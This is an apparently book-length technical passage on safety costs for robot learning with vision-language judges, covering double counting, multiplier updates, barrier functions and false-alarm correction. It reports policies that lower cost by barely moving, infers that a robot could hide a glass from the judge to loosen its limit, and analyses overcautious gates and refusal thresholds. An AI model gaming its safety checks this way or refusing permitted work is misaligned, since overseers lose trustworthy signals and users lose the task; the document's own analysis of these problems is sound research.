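When every event counts twice, a budget meant to allow 10 events per episode allows only 5. Zhang and colleagues set the budget as a share of a baseline's cost, which avoids this problem because the baseline's cost doubles too. If only some events count twice, preventing one of them still lowers the robot's total cost more than preventing an equally harmful event that counts once.

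With separate budgets of d each, the two constraints are J ≤ d and J ≤ d, so the duplicate rules out no policy that a single constraint would allow. The Lagrangian, with J_R as the task reward, is

J_R − λ₁(J − d) − λ₂(J − d) = J_R − (λ₁ + λ₂)(J − d)

Only the sum of the multipliers affects the policy. If the right penalty is 0.09, multipliers of 0.09 and 0 work as well as 0.045 and 0.045. A developer therefore can't treat either multiplier alone as the penalty for that harm.

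The duplicate does change how fast the penalty moves. Each update adds α(J − d) to both multipliers, so their sum rises twice as fast. In the earlier example, the first update gave the direct route over the laptop a penalty of 0.84. With a duplicate, the penalty would be 1.68, more than the 1 point the robot earns for delivering the mug. The penalty also falls twice as fast once the cost is under budget, which makes the oscillation worse. Halving the step size α cancels the effect.

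A summed budget is harder to correct. Doubling it to 2d restores the correct limit on J, but the multiplier then responds to an excess twice as large and applies twice to each event. The penalty per event therefore rises four times as fast as it would without the duplicate.

These results follow from the update rule, and experiments with similar but not identical constraints are consistent with them. Yao and colleagues note that redundant constraints aren't a problem in principle, because weighting all the gradients equally should still lead to the best policy. The overcaution they describe arises during training.

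Lim and Yoo (2026) give a formula in *LOCU* for the size of the combined correction, which shows that costs reinforce each other even when they overlap only partly. For two constraints with equal multipliers and gradients of equal size, the correction is twice as large as for one constraint if the gradients point the same way, 1.73 times if their cosine is 0.5, and 1.41 times if they are at right angles.

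Their method groups constraints whose gradients are almost parallel and uses one from each group to set up the calculation, but it still enforces every constraint. They tested it on a simulated ball that follows a circle while staying within a boundary and between a minimum and maximum speed, with up to three versions of each limit. The method met all the limits and lost about 21% of its return, while the methods they compared it with lost 13–32% and often broke limits. The extra boundary limits ruled out nothing new, but the extra speed limits were tighter than the originals, so these losses are not due to duplication alone.

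### When the costs overlap in part

A judge and a force sensor will rarely agree on every event. Suppose the judge flags 10 events in an episode, the sensor records 6 contacts, and 4 events appear in both lists. The sum is 16, but the number of distinct events is

10 + 6 − 4 = 12

With a summed budget of 12, the robot would be 4 over the limit after causing exactly 12 events, because the 4 shared events are each charged twice. Those 4 are a third of the events but half of the cost, so training puts extra weight on preventing them.

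An event that both the judge and the sensor detect is more likely to be real, so a developer might welcome the double charge. But agreement doesn't show that the event did twice the damage. If the sensor has measured a contact reliably, the contact is no worse when the judge detects it too.

Separate budgets of 10 and 6 would put this robot exactly at both limits, but they don't fix the number of distinct events. A robot that used up both could cause anywhere from 10 events, if every contact was also on the judge's list, to 16, if none was.

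### Taking the maximum or counting the union

The simplest remedy is to count only the larger of the two costs at each step. If each cost is either 0 or 1, a step counts once whether one signal responds or both do. In the example above, this gives the correct total of 12, as long as each event lasts one step and any event that both signals detect triggers them at the same step. The developer has to take the maximum at each step before adding up the steps, because the larger of the two totals is only 10.

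With graded costs, only the larger cost counts. If a broken glass has a cost of 100 and a wet laptop 40, a robot that is about to break the glass has no reason to keep the water off the laptop. Because a judge's scores and DamageSim's points are on different scales, the judge's cost would rarely be the larger one when something breaks.

False alarms cause a more serious problem. If the judge wrongly assigns a cost of 1 at a step, the maximum is already 1, so pressing the elbow against the shelf at that step adds no further cost. If a judge raised false alarms in training as often as the models did in TouchSafeBench's early-warning test, contact would add no cost at more than half of the steps. A separate budget for the force sensor would prevent this.

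Yao and colleagues tested a different kind of maximum, which they call Min-Max. It compares average costs instead of single events, and each update penalises only the cost that is furthest over its budget. In a task where a drone flies in a circle, with a boundary and a maximum speed, Min-Max earned an average reward of 242, compared with 230 when both costs were penalised. The worst cost was at 84% of its limit in both cases. Their own method, which drops near-duplicate gradients, earned 367 with the worst cost at 92% of its limit, so taking the maximum recovered little of the reward lost to the overlap.

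Min-Max did worse when the constraints conflicted. In a similar task with a rolling ball and an added minimum speed, Min-Max earned a reward of 99, compared with 164 for penalising all the costs, and its worst cost was also higher.

### Combining probabilities

A judge may give a probability instead of a yes or no, as *SafeDojo*'s contact predictor does. A common way to combine two probabilities is the noisy-OR, the chance that at least one of two independent events happens:

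p = 1 − (1 − p_s)(1 − p_p)

If the judge gives 0.6 and the contact predictor 0.5, the noisy-OR gives 0.8. The right combination rule depends on how the two events are related.

| Rule | Result | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.1 | The signals concern different harms, and the cost is the expected number of harms |
| Noisy-OR | 0.8 | The harms are independent, and the cost is the chance of at least one |
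| Maximum | 0.6 | The less likely harm happens only when the other one does, and the cost is the chance of at least one |

None of these rules suits two estimates of the same event. If the judge and the predictor each give a 60% chance that the mug will hit the glass, the noisy-OR gives 84%, which neither signal supports. It keeps the cost from exceeding 1 but still counts part of the same risk twice. An average weighted by how reliable each signal has been would make more sense.

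The error grows when a developer applies these formulas across time steps. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, compared them on simulated robot paths. On one set of paths with a true collision probability of 1.01%, adding the probabilities at points along the path gave 22.67%, and the noisy-OR gave 20.35%. Estimating the risk at each point assuming the robot had reached it safely lowered the estimate to 2.04%.

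Checking more points makes the sum grow without limit and pushes the noisy-OR toward 1 for any path. If a judge gave a 5% chance of collision in each of 30 frames, the noisy-OR would be 79%. At twice the frame rate, with the same judgment in each of 60 frames, it would be 95%, so the robot's safety cost would depend on its camera settings.

Janson and colleagues point out that such estimates may still rank paths correctly, so they can be useful for penalising risk. A correct ranking is not enough for a budget, because a budget limits the absolute level of risk.

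### Leaving contact to the sensors

Another remedy is to remove the overlap between the costs. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives the example of a self-driving car with separate penalties for collisions and repair costs, both of which apply in a crash. Deleting either penalty would leave something unpenalized, because the collision penalty also covers harm to people and the repair penalty also discourages driving that wears out the car. The paper suggests moving the shared part into a term of its own or removing it from all but one of the penalties.

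For the mug robot, the developer could use the force sensor's cost for contact and the judge's cost only as a residual cost, covering what the sensor can't measure, such as water above a laptop. The developer would then drop one of the five questions that Tayal and Nambi put to their VLM, which asks whether the robot is touching an obstacle now. The two costs can keep separate budgets, and nobody has to match flags to contacts.

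Assigning each harm to either the judge or the sensors removes a backup, however. If the robot's only force sensor is in its wrist and the judge no longer covers contact, the robot incurs no cost for pressing its elbow against a shelf. The division therefore has to be based on what this robot's sensors detect, not on what a sensor could measure in principle.

The robot also loses early warnings, which are useful because they penalise a dangerous approach before anything breaks. Suppose a well-calibrated judge gives one warning of 0.6 on each of 100 approaches to the glass, and 60 of those approaches end in a collision that breaks it. The warnings add 60 and the collisions add another 60, so the total penalty for 60 broken glasses is 120.

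The developer could keep the warnings without this inflation by charging only for changes in the estimated risk. A warning of 0.6 adds a cost of 0.6. If the mug then hits the glass, the collision adds the remaining 0.4, and if the mug passes safely, the 0.6 is subtracted. The total is always 1 or 0, so the judge affects only the timing of the cost. However, the subtraction is a negative cost, and constrained training methods usually assume that costs are never negative. This scheme follows from the arithmetic and hasn't been tried on a robot with a judge and a force sensor.

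### Counting events instead of steps

The fallen glass that the judge flags for 30 steps needs a different remedy. The developer can merge flags into events, for example by treating flags about the same object as one event if the gaps between them are shorter than a second. The 30 flags and the impact just before them then have a total cost of 1.

SafeVLA assigns a single cost of 1, at the last step of the unsafe sequence, when a robot violates the blind-spot, fragile-collection or critical-point rules. For the corner and dangerous-equipment rules, it assigns a cost at every step in violation. Zhang and colleagues leave better cost assignment for sequences to future work.

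Whether a lasting flag represents new risk depends on the scene. Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023), in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, distinguish three cases:

- **Falling rocks:** Each moment brings a fresh chance of being hit, so the risk builds up with time.
- **A minefield at sea:** A boat faces new risk only in water it hasn't yet covered.
- **A pillar in an uncertain place:** The pillar is either in the robot's path or not, so checking more often adds no risk.

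Holding the mug above the laptop is most like the falling rocks because the arm could jerk at any step, so a cost at every step is reasonable. A wine glass that the camera can't locate exactly is more like the pillar. A glass that has already fallen is no longer at risk of falling, so the fall should add a cost only once.

Merging flags for separate harms gives the robot a bad incentive. One clip on SafeVLA's project page shows a robot without safety training repeatedly hitting a drawer with its arm before it picks up a bowl. If those blows counted as one event, no blow after the first would add to the cost. The robot might even learn to stay in contact with the drawer, because moving away and touching it again would start a new event and add another 1 to the cost.

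If the merging window is too short, a judge whose output flickers can split one event into several, and if it is too long, two broken glasses count as one event. Merging also makes the cost depend on what happened earlier. The policy and the critic therefore need information about whether an event is already under way. Otherwise, the same contact will appear to have a cost of 1 at some times and 0 at others.

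A compromise is to assign a cost of 1 when an event starts and a small additional cost for each step it lasts. At 0.02 per step, a 30-step flag would add 1.6 in total, compared with 30 if every step added 1, and the robot would still have a reason to end the contact.

### One event, two harms

Counting an event twice is right when it does two kinds of damage. If the mug knocks the glass over and water from the mug spills on the laptop, the owner loses a glass and a laptop. DamageSim adds mechanical and fluid damage together for this reason. A useful test is whether the robot could have prevented one harm without preventing the other. It could have knocked the glass over with an empty mug, or spilled the water without touching the glass, so these are two harms.

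SafeVLA's corner and blind-spot rules fail this test when they respond to the same bump. The corner rule describes where the collision happened and the blind-spot rule describes why the robot didn't avoid it, but the bump is a single harm. The fragile-collection rule describes what the collision did to other objects. In the clip with three labels, it would be reasonable to charge once for hitting the table and once for the items that moved, but not a third time for failing to keep track of the table.

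A developer may still want a higher cost for hitting a recently seen object, since the robot had a better chance of avoiding it. Explicitly setting that cost to 2 would be better than letting two overlapping rules add up to it, because the developer could then see the weight and change it.

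## Using the judge to adjust a measured constraint

A developer can also avoid counting the broken glass twice by not giving the judge a separate cost. The measured cost then defines the constraint, and the judge only changes how the robot trains or how strict a physical limit is.

### A danger score in the multiplier update

VLM-Safe-RL, a training method for simulated cars, takes this approach. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, published in September 2026, describes the method and tests which parts have any effect. The simulator supplies the measured cost, mainly for collisions, and the budget is 25 per episode. The judge is CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, and training doesn't change it.

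CLIP compares images of the scene with four descriptions of good driving and four of danger, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". The positive and danger scores are the images' average matches with these two groups, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. The policy never receives the images, so the scores can affect it only through training.

The positive score adds a bonus to the reward at each step. The bonus is 0.1 times the score, times a confidence weight between 0 and 1 that grows with the gap between the two scores. The danger score enters the multiplier update instead. If J is the average collision cost, d the budget and c̄ the average danger score over an epoch (a batch of 20,000 steps), the update is

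λ ← max(0, λ + α[(J − d) + η(c̄ − τ)])

The reference level τ is 0.5 and the weight η is 0.01. The actual optimiser also rescales each step, which doesn't change where the multiplier settles.

### Why the danger score only shifts the budget

Rearranging the terms in the square brackets gives

J − [d − η(c̄ − τ)]

This is the standard update with a budget of d − η(c̄ − τ) instead of d. On FormulaOne, a simulated race track with 200 barriers, the average danger score c̄ was 0.624. The adjustment lowered the budget by 0.01 × (0.624 − 0.5) ≈ 0.0012, from 25 to 24.9988.

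No judge could cause a shift larger than 0.005 at this weight, because a score between 0 and 1 can't differ from 0.5 by more than 0.5. By comparison, the median gap between the measured cost and the budget was 15.2 across 8,572 updates from 189 training runs. Recalculating the multiplier without the judge's term changed it by at most 0.00036 in any run.

The weight would have to be far larger to matter. These figures follow from the formula and the average score of 0.624.

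| Effect on the budget of 25 | Weight needed | Multiple of the weight used |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten it by 1 | 8 | 800 |
| Tighten it by 10% | 20 | 2,000 |
| Tighten it by 15.2, the median gap | 123 | 12,300 |

A larger weight alone wouldn't make the judge useful, because its average score hardly changed. CLIP's epoch averages on FormulaOne stayed between 0.607 and 0.629, so a weight of 20 would have nearly the same effect as setting the budget to 22.5 without a judge. The weight would have to be about 45 for that whole range to change the budget by 1. At that weight, the average score would also permanently lower the budget by 5.6, unless the developer raised τ to about 0.62.

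The reference level of 0.5 causes another problem, even with a perfect judge. Suppose the judge outputs 1 when the car is touching something and 0 otherwise. A car exactly at the budget is in contact for 25 of 1,000 steps, so the judge's average output is 0.025. Because this is below 0.5, the update would loosen the budget slightly.

A judge whose average score rises with the measured cost doesn't escape this result. If c̄ = a + bJ, the multiplier stops changing when

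J = [d − η(a − τ)] / (1 + ηb)

Everything on the right is a constant, so the judge has again only replaced one fixed budget with another.

### How averaging erases a warning

A useful warning comes before the harm. Suppose the judge's score for the mug robot is normally 0.6 and rises to 0.9 for the five steps just before the mug hits the wine glass. A second judge's score is also normally 0.6, but it rises to 0.9 for the five steps after the impact. Both judges have the same average score over the epoch, so the multiplier changes by the same amount.

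The multiplier also changes only after the epoch's episodes finish, and raising it gives the robot no information about which steps led up to a collision. According to the September analysis, this would be true even with a perfect detector.

The reward bonus avoids the averaging problem because it applies at each step, but it can warn the robot only if the scores change before a collision. The paper tested this on 180 FormulaOne episodes from each of two policies by comparing steps shortly before contact with other contact-free steps, looking 1 to 40 steps (up to 1.6 seconds) ahead. If scores rose before contact, the step before a collision would score higher more than half the time. All 96 results were below half, ranging from 15% to just under 50%. Ranking by the number of steps since the start of the episode did better, at 51–61%.

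The positive score fell before a collision, as it should. But the danger score also fell, when it should have risen, and it barely varied, with a mean of 0.626 and a standard deviation of 0.0065. The confidence weight also missed the paper's preset standard for a warning, even when read in reverse. So the images may have contained a weak hint of the coming collision, but the score that entered the multiplier update didn't reflect it.

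A larger model, Qwen2-VL-7B, didn't solve the problem. Its epoch averages stayed between 0.577 and 0.648 in three training runs, although the final collision costs ranged from 24.9 to 77.7. A current VLM might recognise danger earlier than these two older models, but averaging its scores over an epoch would still discard the timing.

### Fewer catastrophes in one setting, more in another

The paper compared VLM-Safe-RL with PPO-Lagrangian, the standard method, which has one multiplier and no judge. It tested both in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and in Bullet Safety-Gym, where a small car has to reach a goal among puddles and a moving box. A "catastrophe" is an episode whose cost is more than four times the budget.

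| Setting | Training runs per method | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP | 95% interval for the change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

The method helped on Hard, which has the densest traffic and the largest maps, and made no detectable difference on Medium or Bullet. On Easy, all three runs were worse with CLIP, though three runs per method are too few for an exact test to rule out chance. The paper doesn't identify the cause.

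The Hard result is also less certain than its interval implies. When the researchers retrained the same configuration five times, the catastrophe rate was 27.6%, only 4 points below the rate without CLIP. But three different sets of descriptions all lowered the rate on Hard and raised it on Easy. One set contained only "the car is driving safely" and "the car is in an unsafe situation", so the exact wording probably doesn't explain the pattern.

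Since the danger score had almost no effect on the multiplier, any real effect must come mainly from the reward bonus. The confidence weight did little to select particular frames, since its median was 0.90–0.98 in sample videos from Hard. The bonus therefore added up to about 62 points over a full episode, and if it varied as little as the danger score did, a car could earn much of it by standing still. The experiments don't separate the bonus from the confidence weight, so they can't show how either one changed the driving.

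### The same method, three months earlier

In June, the same researchers had called the danger score "anticipatory" and argued that it let the multiplier respond before collisions accumulated (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026, *Seeing Before Colliding*). Their main illustration was a single FormulaOne episode in which the score rose several steps before the collision cost did. The September test of 360 episodes showed no such pattern.

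Tetteh and Fleming also pointed to a graph in which the multiplier rose faster with the danger score than without it. In September, they reported that the average multipliers differed by at most 0.029 over the 39 epochs that all the runs completed, and neither was always higher. In the June paper, the update has separate step sizes, 0.035 for the collision cost and 0.01 for the danger score. Even that version would shift the budget by only (0.01 / 0.035) × 0.124 ≈ 0.035.

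The driving results also changed. In June, catastrophes fell from 41% to 26% on MetaDrive Medium, with no clear gain on Easy or Hard. In September, the Medium gain disappeared and only Hard improved. The later evaluation used 50 episodes per run instead of 20, kept the traffic fixed and started a new simulator for each episode. Previously, a reused simulator had carried information between episodes. The trained policies also differed, so no single change explains the reversal.

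The June paper described its test scenarios as held out from training. The September analysis found that the simulator maps the test numbers back into the pool of training scenarios, so neither version shows how the cars would drive on unfamiliar roads.

### When low cost means little movement

The strongest claim from June was that the method kept a high return on FormulaOne while staying within budget, but that return included the CLIP bonus. The five runs behind the claim averaged a return of 31.8 at the end of training, but only 0.06 when the September analysis tested them without the bonus.

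None of the cars had learned to drive the track. In 1,000 test episodes, no policy completed even the first of the seven stages. The cars with the lowest costs mostly just hadn't gone very far:

| Method on FormulaOne | Average distance | Average collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, with no safety constraint | 5.7 | 342 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, with no judge | 3.5 | 86 |
| VLM-Safe-RL with the confidence weight | 2.3 | 16 |

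Across the six methods tested, the correlation between distance and cost was 0.98, though much of that correlation comes from the two methods that travelled furthest. Dividing cost by distance wouldn't make the comparison fair, because the barriers cluster near checkpoints that a car never reaches if it travels only a short way.

The same problem may affect the improvement on MetaDrive Hard. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and almost no return, compared with 5.2% without it. Most of these came from two of the ten training runs. The average return still improved, from −653 to −468, so passivity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

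The mug robot can minimize its safety costs by leaving the mug where it is. Reporting the share of episodes in which it delivers the mug without exceeding a limit would reveal this behavior, because a robot that doesn't move would score zero.

### Letting a VLM choose the arm's stiffness

A judge that acts while the robot is moving can preserve the timing of a warning. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM to set how stiffly a robot arm follows the commands of an existing VLA. It changes the controller without retraining the policy.

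Most VLAs output target positions, and a stiff controller pushes towards the target even if something is in the way. Impedance control makes the arm behave like a spring with a damper. If the target lies 5 cm inside a shelf, the arm presses with 50 newtons once it comes to rest at a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, or 20 newtons at a stiffness of 400.

A VLM such as GPT-4o-mini receives two camera images, the instruction and the measured force. It first classifies the arm as moving freely, approaching an object, in contact or retreating, then sets a stiffness for each direction. The prompt specifies the highest stiffness for free motion and the lowest for contact, with lower stiffness along the arm's direction of travel.

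The VLM updates these values about once a second, but the controller runs 1,000 times a second and can react much sooner. It calculates

final stiffness = VLM's stiffness × force factor

The force factor lies between 0.2 and 1 and falls when the measured force exceeds a safe level. If the VLM wrongly chooses a stiffness of 1,000, the controller can reduce it to 200, which would lower the force in the shelf example from 50 newtons to 10. But this correction starts only after the force has become too high. The force factor also can't raise the stiffness if the VLM chooses too little to push a heavy box.

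Zhang and colleagues tested the system with three VLAs on eight simulated tasks, such as inserting a peg and opening a drawer. A trial failed if the force exceeded 30 newtons in three consecutive readings. The average success rate rose from 9.86% to 17.29%, with gains on seven of the eight tasks. Many trials without the system ended because of excessive force, while most failures with it came from slipping or slight misalignment, which are less dangerous.

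The comparison doesn't show how much the VLM contributed. The system replaced a position controller with a spring-like one, added the force factor and let a VLM choose the stiffness, all at once. A spring-like controller with a low, fixed stiffness might have achieved some of the same improvement, but the paper doesn't test one.

On a real Franka arm, the system used a stiffness of 400–600 to wipe a whiteboard and 800–1,000 to push a 3 kg box. The forces stayed within the safe range in the recorded trials, but the paper gives no success rates for these trials.

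The most dangerous mistake would be to mistake contact for free motion, because the prompt calls for the highest stiffness in free motion. The VLMs in TouchSafeBench often missed contact when they had only images. Zhang and colleagues include the force reading for this reason. They also warn that the VLM may choose poorly for unfamiliar objects.

### Regulating a control barrier function

A control barrier function measures how far a robot is from an unsafe state. It is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. A filter uses it to limit how fast the robot approaches that boundary, and changes the robot's command as little as possible to stay within the limit.

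Chen and Chandra (2026), in *Dynamic Control Barrier Function Regulation with Vision-Language Models*, apply this to a wheeled robot. For each obstacle, the function is

h = distance² − R²

Distance is measured between the centres of the robot and the obstacle, and R is the sum of their radii plus any extra padding. The filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

As the robot gets closer, h shrinks and the robot has to slow its approach. The smaller k is, the earlier it has to slow down. The table gives the highest speed at which the robot may drive straight towards a stationary obstacle when R is 1 metre, calculated from the two formulas.

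| Gap to the obstacle | k = 0.1 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.13 m/s | 0.80 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.04 m/s | 0.25 m/s |

The judge changes k but not R, so it affects how quickly the robot may approach an obstacle, not where the boundary lies. In theory, the robot never crosses the boundary of a stationary obstacle, whatever the value of k. In practice it can, probably because a real robot can't turn or brake instantly.

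Every half second, the robot sends a camera image to LLaVA-1.5 7B, a small VLM, which returns a collision risk between 0 and 1. A higher risk gives a lower k. The reply takes 0.7 seconds on average, and the robot can travel 35 cm in that time at its top speed of 0.5 metres per second. The filter runs 60 times a second without waiting for the reply.

Chen and Chandra cap k to protect the robot from late or unsafe VLM replies. The cap depends only on the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle. While the VLM's reply is recent, the filter uses the lower of the VLM's value and the cap. Once the reply is too old, the filter ignores it and uses a cap that is stricter near obstacles.

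They tested the system in four simulated scenarios, each in a plain environment and a warehouse, for a total of eight setups.

| Version | Setups in which the robot reached the goal | Setups with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| VLM with the cap | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| VLM without the cap | 6 of 8 | 2 |
| Fixed low k | 7 of 8 | 0 |
| Fixed high k | 2 of 8 | 6 |

The fixed low value was safe but slow. It made paths 3.2 metres longer on average, and in one warehouse scenario with moving obstacles the robot ran out of time. With the VLM and the cap, the robot took shorter routes by passing closer to obstacles. When an obstacle moved towards it in the warehouse, the robot left a gap of 11 cm, compared with 3.1 metres with the fixed low value.

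These results are stronger evidence for the cap than for the judge. Removing the cap led to collisions, but Chen and Chandra didn't test the cap without the VLM. They argue that the VLM can respond to blocked views and tight passages that a distance measurement misses. Their argument is plausible, but the prompt also gives the VLM the robot's speed and the value of h for the nearest obstacle, so part of its answer may repeat the measurement.

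The fallback can also let the robot speed up just because the VLM's last reply has expired. Suppose the VLM outputs a high risk because a person could step out of a doorway, and the robot is far from any measured obstacle. When that reply expires, the filter switches to a cap based on distance, which may be much higher than the VLM's cautious value. This follows from the formulas, but the experiments don't include such a case.

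### Adjusting a limit instead of adding a cost

When the judge adjusts a physical limit, the sensor still counts each event only once, but the judge's mistakes can change which events the sensor counts. Suppose the mug hits the wine glass with a force of 25 newtons. One developer keeps the force limit at 20 newtons and gives the judge a separate cost. Another lets the judge set the limit to 5 newtons for fragile objects and 50 for sturdy ones.

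| Design | Total cost if the judge recognises the glass | Total cost if the judge mistakes it for sturdy plastic |
|---|---|---|
| Judge adds a cost of 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Judge sets the force limit | 1 | 0 |

The second design avoids double counting when the judge is right, but when the judge is wrong, it assigns no cost to the broken glass, even though the sensor measured the impact correctly. The first design still has the sensor as a backup.

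The opposite mistake also affects the measured budget. If the judge wrongly classifies the shelf as fragile, the elbow may incur a cost for pressing on it with a harmless 10 newtons. This false alarm uses up the measured budget and raises the penalty for all contact, including dangerous contact. A separate semantic budget would have protected the measured one.

A robot trained this way could also learn to exploit the judge. If the judge lowers the force limit to 5 newtons when it sees the glass, the robot can make the task easier by approaching from an angle that hides the glass. None of these three systems trains a policy against a force limit set by a judge, so this risk is inferred from the incentives, not observed in an experiment. The task tags in SafeVLA-Bench also change which limits apply, but people assign them in advance, so the robot can't influence them.

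A wrong stiffness in CompliantVLA-adaptor may make the arm press too hard, but it doesn't change the 30-newton rule that ends a trial. Similarly, a wrong risk score can't raise k above the cap. Both systems have a measured bound that the judge can't change. A judge that sets the force limit itself has no such bound unless the developer adds one.

Adjusting a force limit also doesn't keep the mug out of the space above the laptop. The developer needs a new constraint for that, such as a barrier around that space. *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models for Semantically Safe Dual-Robot Control via Control Barrier Functions* adds such constraints to a two-robot system, using a language model to identify the unsafe relations and poses, much as the filter by Brunke and colleagues does. Earlier, *ASMA* (2024) built barrier functions for drones from both the camera scene and the spoken or written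 instruction.

The developer should record the raw force as well as the cost, whichever limit the judge adjusts. If the judge raises a limit from 20 newtons to 50, the cost can fall even if the robot applies just as much force.

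## Whether an unsure judge should make the robot more cautious

Suppose the judge estimates a 60% chance that the mug holds water. If the judge is well calibrated, 60% of the mugs it rates this way do hold water, so a cost of 0.6 for each step above the laptop is correct on average. A developer who sets a higher cost needs a reason, and the usual one is that the 60% estimate may be wrong.

Some errors are random. A judge may give different answers to the same image, as happened with about 11% of one set of clips in TouchSafeBench. Other errors are systematic. A judge that labels every dark mug as full will repeat the error each time it is shown the image. The scene may also be unfamiliar. If the robot carries a vacuum flask and the judge has seen only open mugs, its answer may be little better than a guess, even if its stated confidence is high.

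### Adding a margin for doubt

The pessimistic rule charges for doubt directly:

cost = mean + k × spread

The cost is the mean of several verdicts on the same step plus k times their spread (the standard deviation), where the developer chooses k. The verdicts can come from one judge queried repeatedly or from several judges. If six of ten verdicts are "unsafe" (1) and the rest are "safe" (0), the mean is 0.6 and the spread is 0.49, so a k of 0.5 gives a cost of 0.84. A k of 1 gives a cost of 1.09, which is higher than if all ten verdicts were "unsafe", so a developer should cap the cost at 1.

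Safe reinforcement learning has used similar rules for years, mostly for a critic's forecast of future cost. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) attributes unstable multipliers to inaccurate cost estimates and trains a deliberately conservative critic. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the cost estimates for unsafe actions and for actions unlike those in the training data. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four critics and uses their highest forecast, so the robot is more careful when they disagree.

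*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) adds an uncertainty penalty to the cost. The penalty shrinks as the robot collects more episodes and learns a better model of its surroundings. A VLM judge that is frozen during training doesn't learn from those episodes, so a margin based on its uncertainty would not shrink over time.

The usual argument for pessimism is that a missed hazard costs more than a needless pause. *SAFE* (2025), which detects failures in VLAs, makes this point about safety-critical environments. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, puts numbers on it for a robot that can execute, question or refuse an instruction. Executing an unsafe instruction costs 20, asking about an unsafe one costs 2, and asking about a clear one costs 1. If the instruction is either clear, with probability p, or unsafe, the robot should execute it only when

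20(1 − p) < p + 2(1 − p), so p > 18/19

A 6% chance of danger is therefore enough to justify a question. This rule is very cautious even though it has no spread term, because all of its caution comes from the cost assigned to the harm. A developer who gives a wet laptop a high cost and then adds a margin because laptops are expensive counts the expense twice.

A better reason for a margin is that a policy that tries thousands of routes during training will tend to settle on those where the judge's cost estimate is too low. This is a problem when the errors come from bias or unfamiliar scenes. Random errors matter less because they average out over many episodes.

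Repeated queries mostly measure random variation in a judge's answers. A judge that mistakes every dark mug for a full one gives ten identical answers, so the measured spread is zero. Derner found a related problem in a gate that queried a language model ten times about each instruction. The answers were often unanimous, and the robot's action then depended on one fitted constant, the probability reserved for answers that never came up. In two of six model configurations, a gate that used only these answers never let the robot execute a clear instruction. Adding the model's graded ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk solved this. On a set of navigation instructions from other researchers, this addition lowered the average loss in those two configurations from 0.49 to 0.13 and 0.09.

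Rewording a question reveals more about a judge's uncertainty than repeating it verbatim. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) use several prompts per query to improve a VLA's confidence estimates. A developer could also vary the camera or the model, although models trained on similar images may make the same mistakes.

### The false-alarm floor

If a judge flags 22% of safe steps and the budget allows flags on 10% of steps, even a perfectly safe robot stays over budget. The same would happen at TouchSafeBench's error rates. With 100-step episodes and a step size of 0.01, the multiplier reaches 6 after 50 batches, so the penalty for each flag is six times the reward for delivering the mug.

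If the judge's false alarms come at random, the robot can do little about them, and the penalties add noise that obscures the task reward. If they come whenever the robot holds a mug, it can avoid the penalties by never picking up a mug. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, show the effect of an excessive penalty weight in simulated StarCraft battles with a cost for casualties. When the penalty weight was five times the value that gave cost and reward equal weight, the agents avoided combat and won no battles.

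A margin can raise this floor. The table compares two judges with the same false-alarm rate, at k = 0.5 and with many repeated queries per step.

| Cause of the false alarms | Average spread | Floor without a margin | Floor with a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: each answer on a safe step has a 22% chance of being "unsafe" | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Bias: the judge always flags the same 22% of safe steps | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

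The margin nearly doubles the floor for the noisy judge, and taking a vote among its answers is an easier remedy. If the answers are independent, flagging a step only when at least six out of ten are "unsafe" cuts false alarms from 22% to about 1%. Neither the margin nor the vote changes anything for the biased judge. These figures follow from the formula, and no experiment has tested them on a robot.

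Training without a multiplier avoids the runaway penalty. Tayal and Nambi report that their method, which switches between pursuing reward and recovering safety, cut safety costs by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points compared with SafeVLA. But the method's safety critic learns from VLM scores, so false alarms could still make safe situations look unsafe and send the robot into recovery unnecessarily.

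### Correcting the flagged rate

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. The judge flags some unsafe steps correctly and some safe steps by mistake, so

flagged rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

With 30% of steps flagged, a recall of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.22, the true rate is (0.30 − 0.22) / (0.60 − 0.22) = 0.21. This formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

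*Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the limit instead of the estimate. A limit of 0.10 on the true rate becomes a limit of 0.22 + 0.38 × 0.10 = 0.258 on the flagged rate. The perfectly safe robot, with a flagged rate of 0.22, would be within budget, and its multiplier would fall.

The correction works only on averages. For a single step, the same formula gives a cost of 2.05 if the judge flags the step and −0.58 if it doesn't. These costs average 0 for safe steps and 1 for unsafe ones, but the negative cost would reward the robot for staying in situations that the judge rarely flags, whether or not they are safe.

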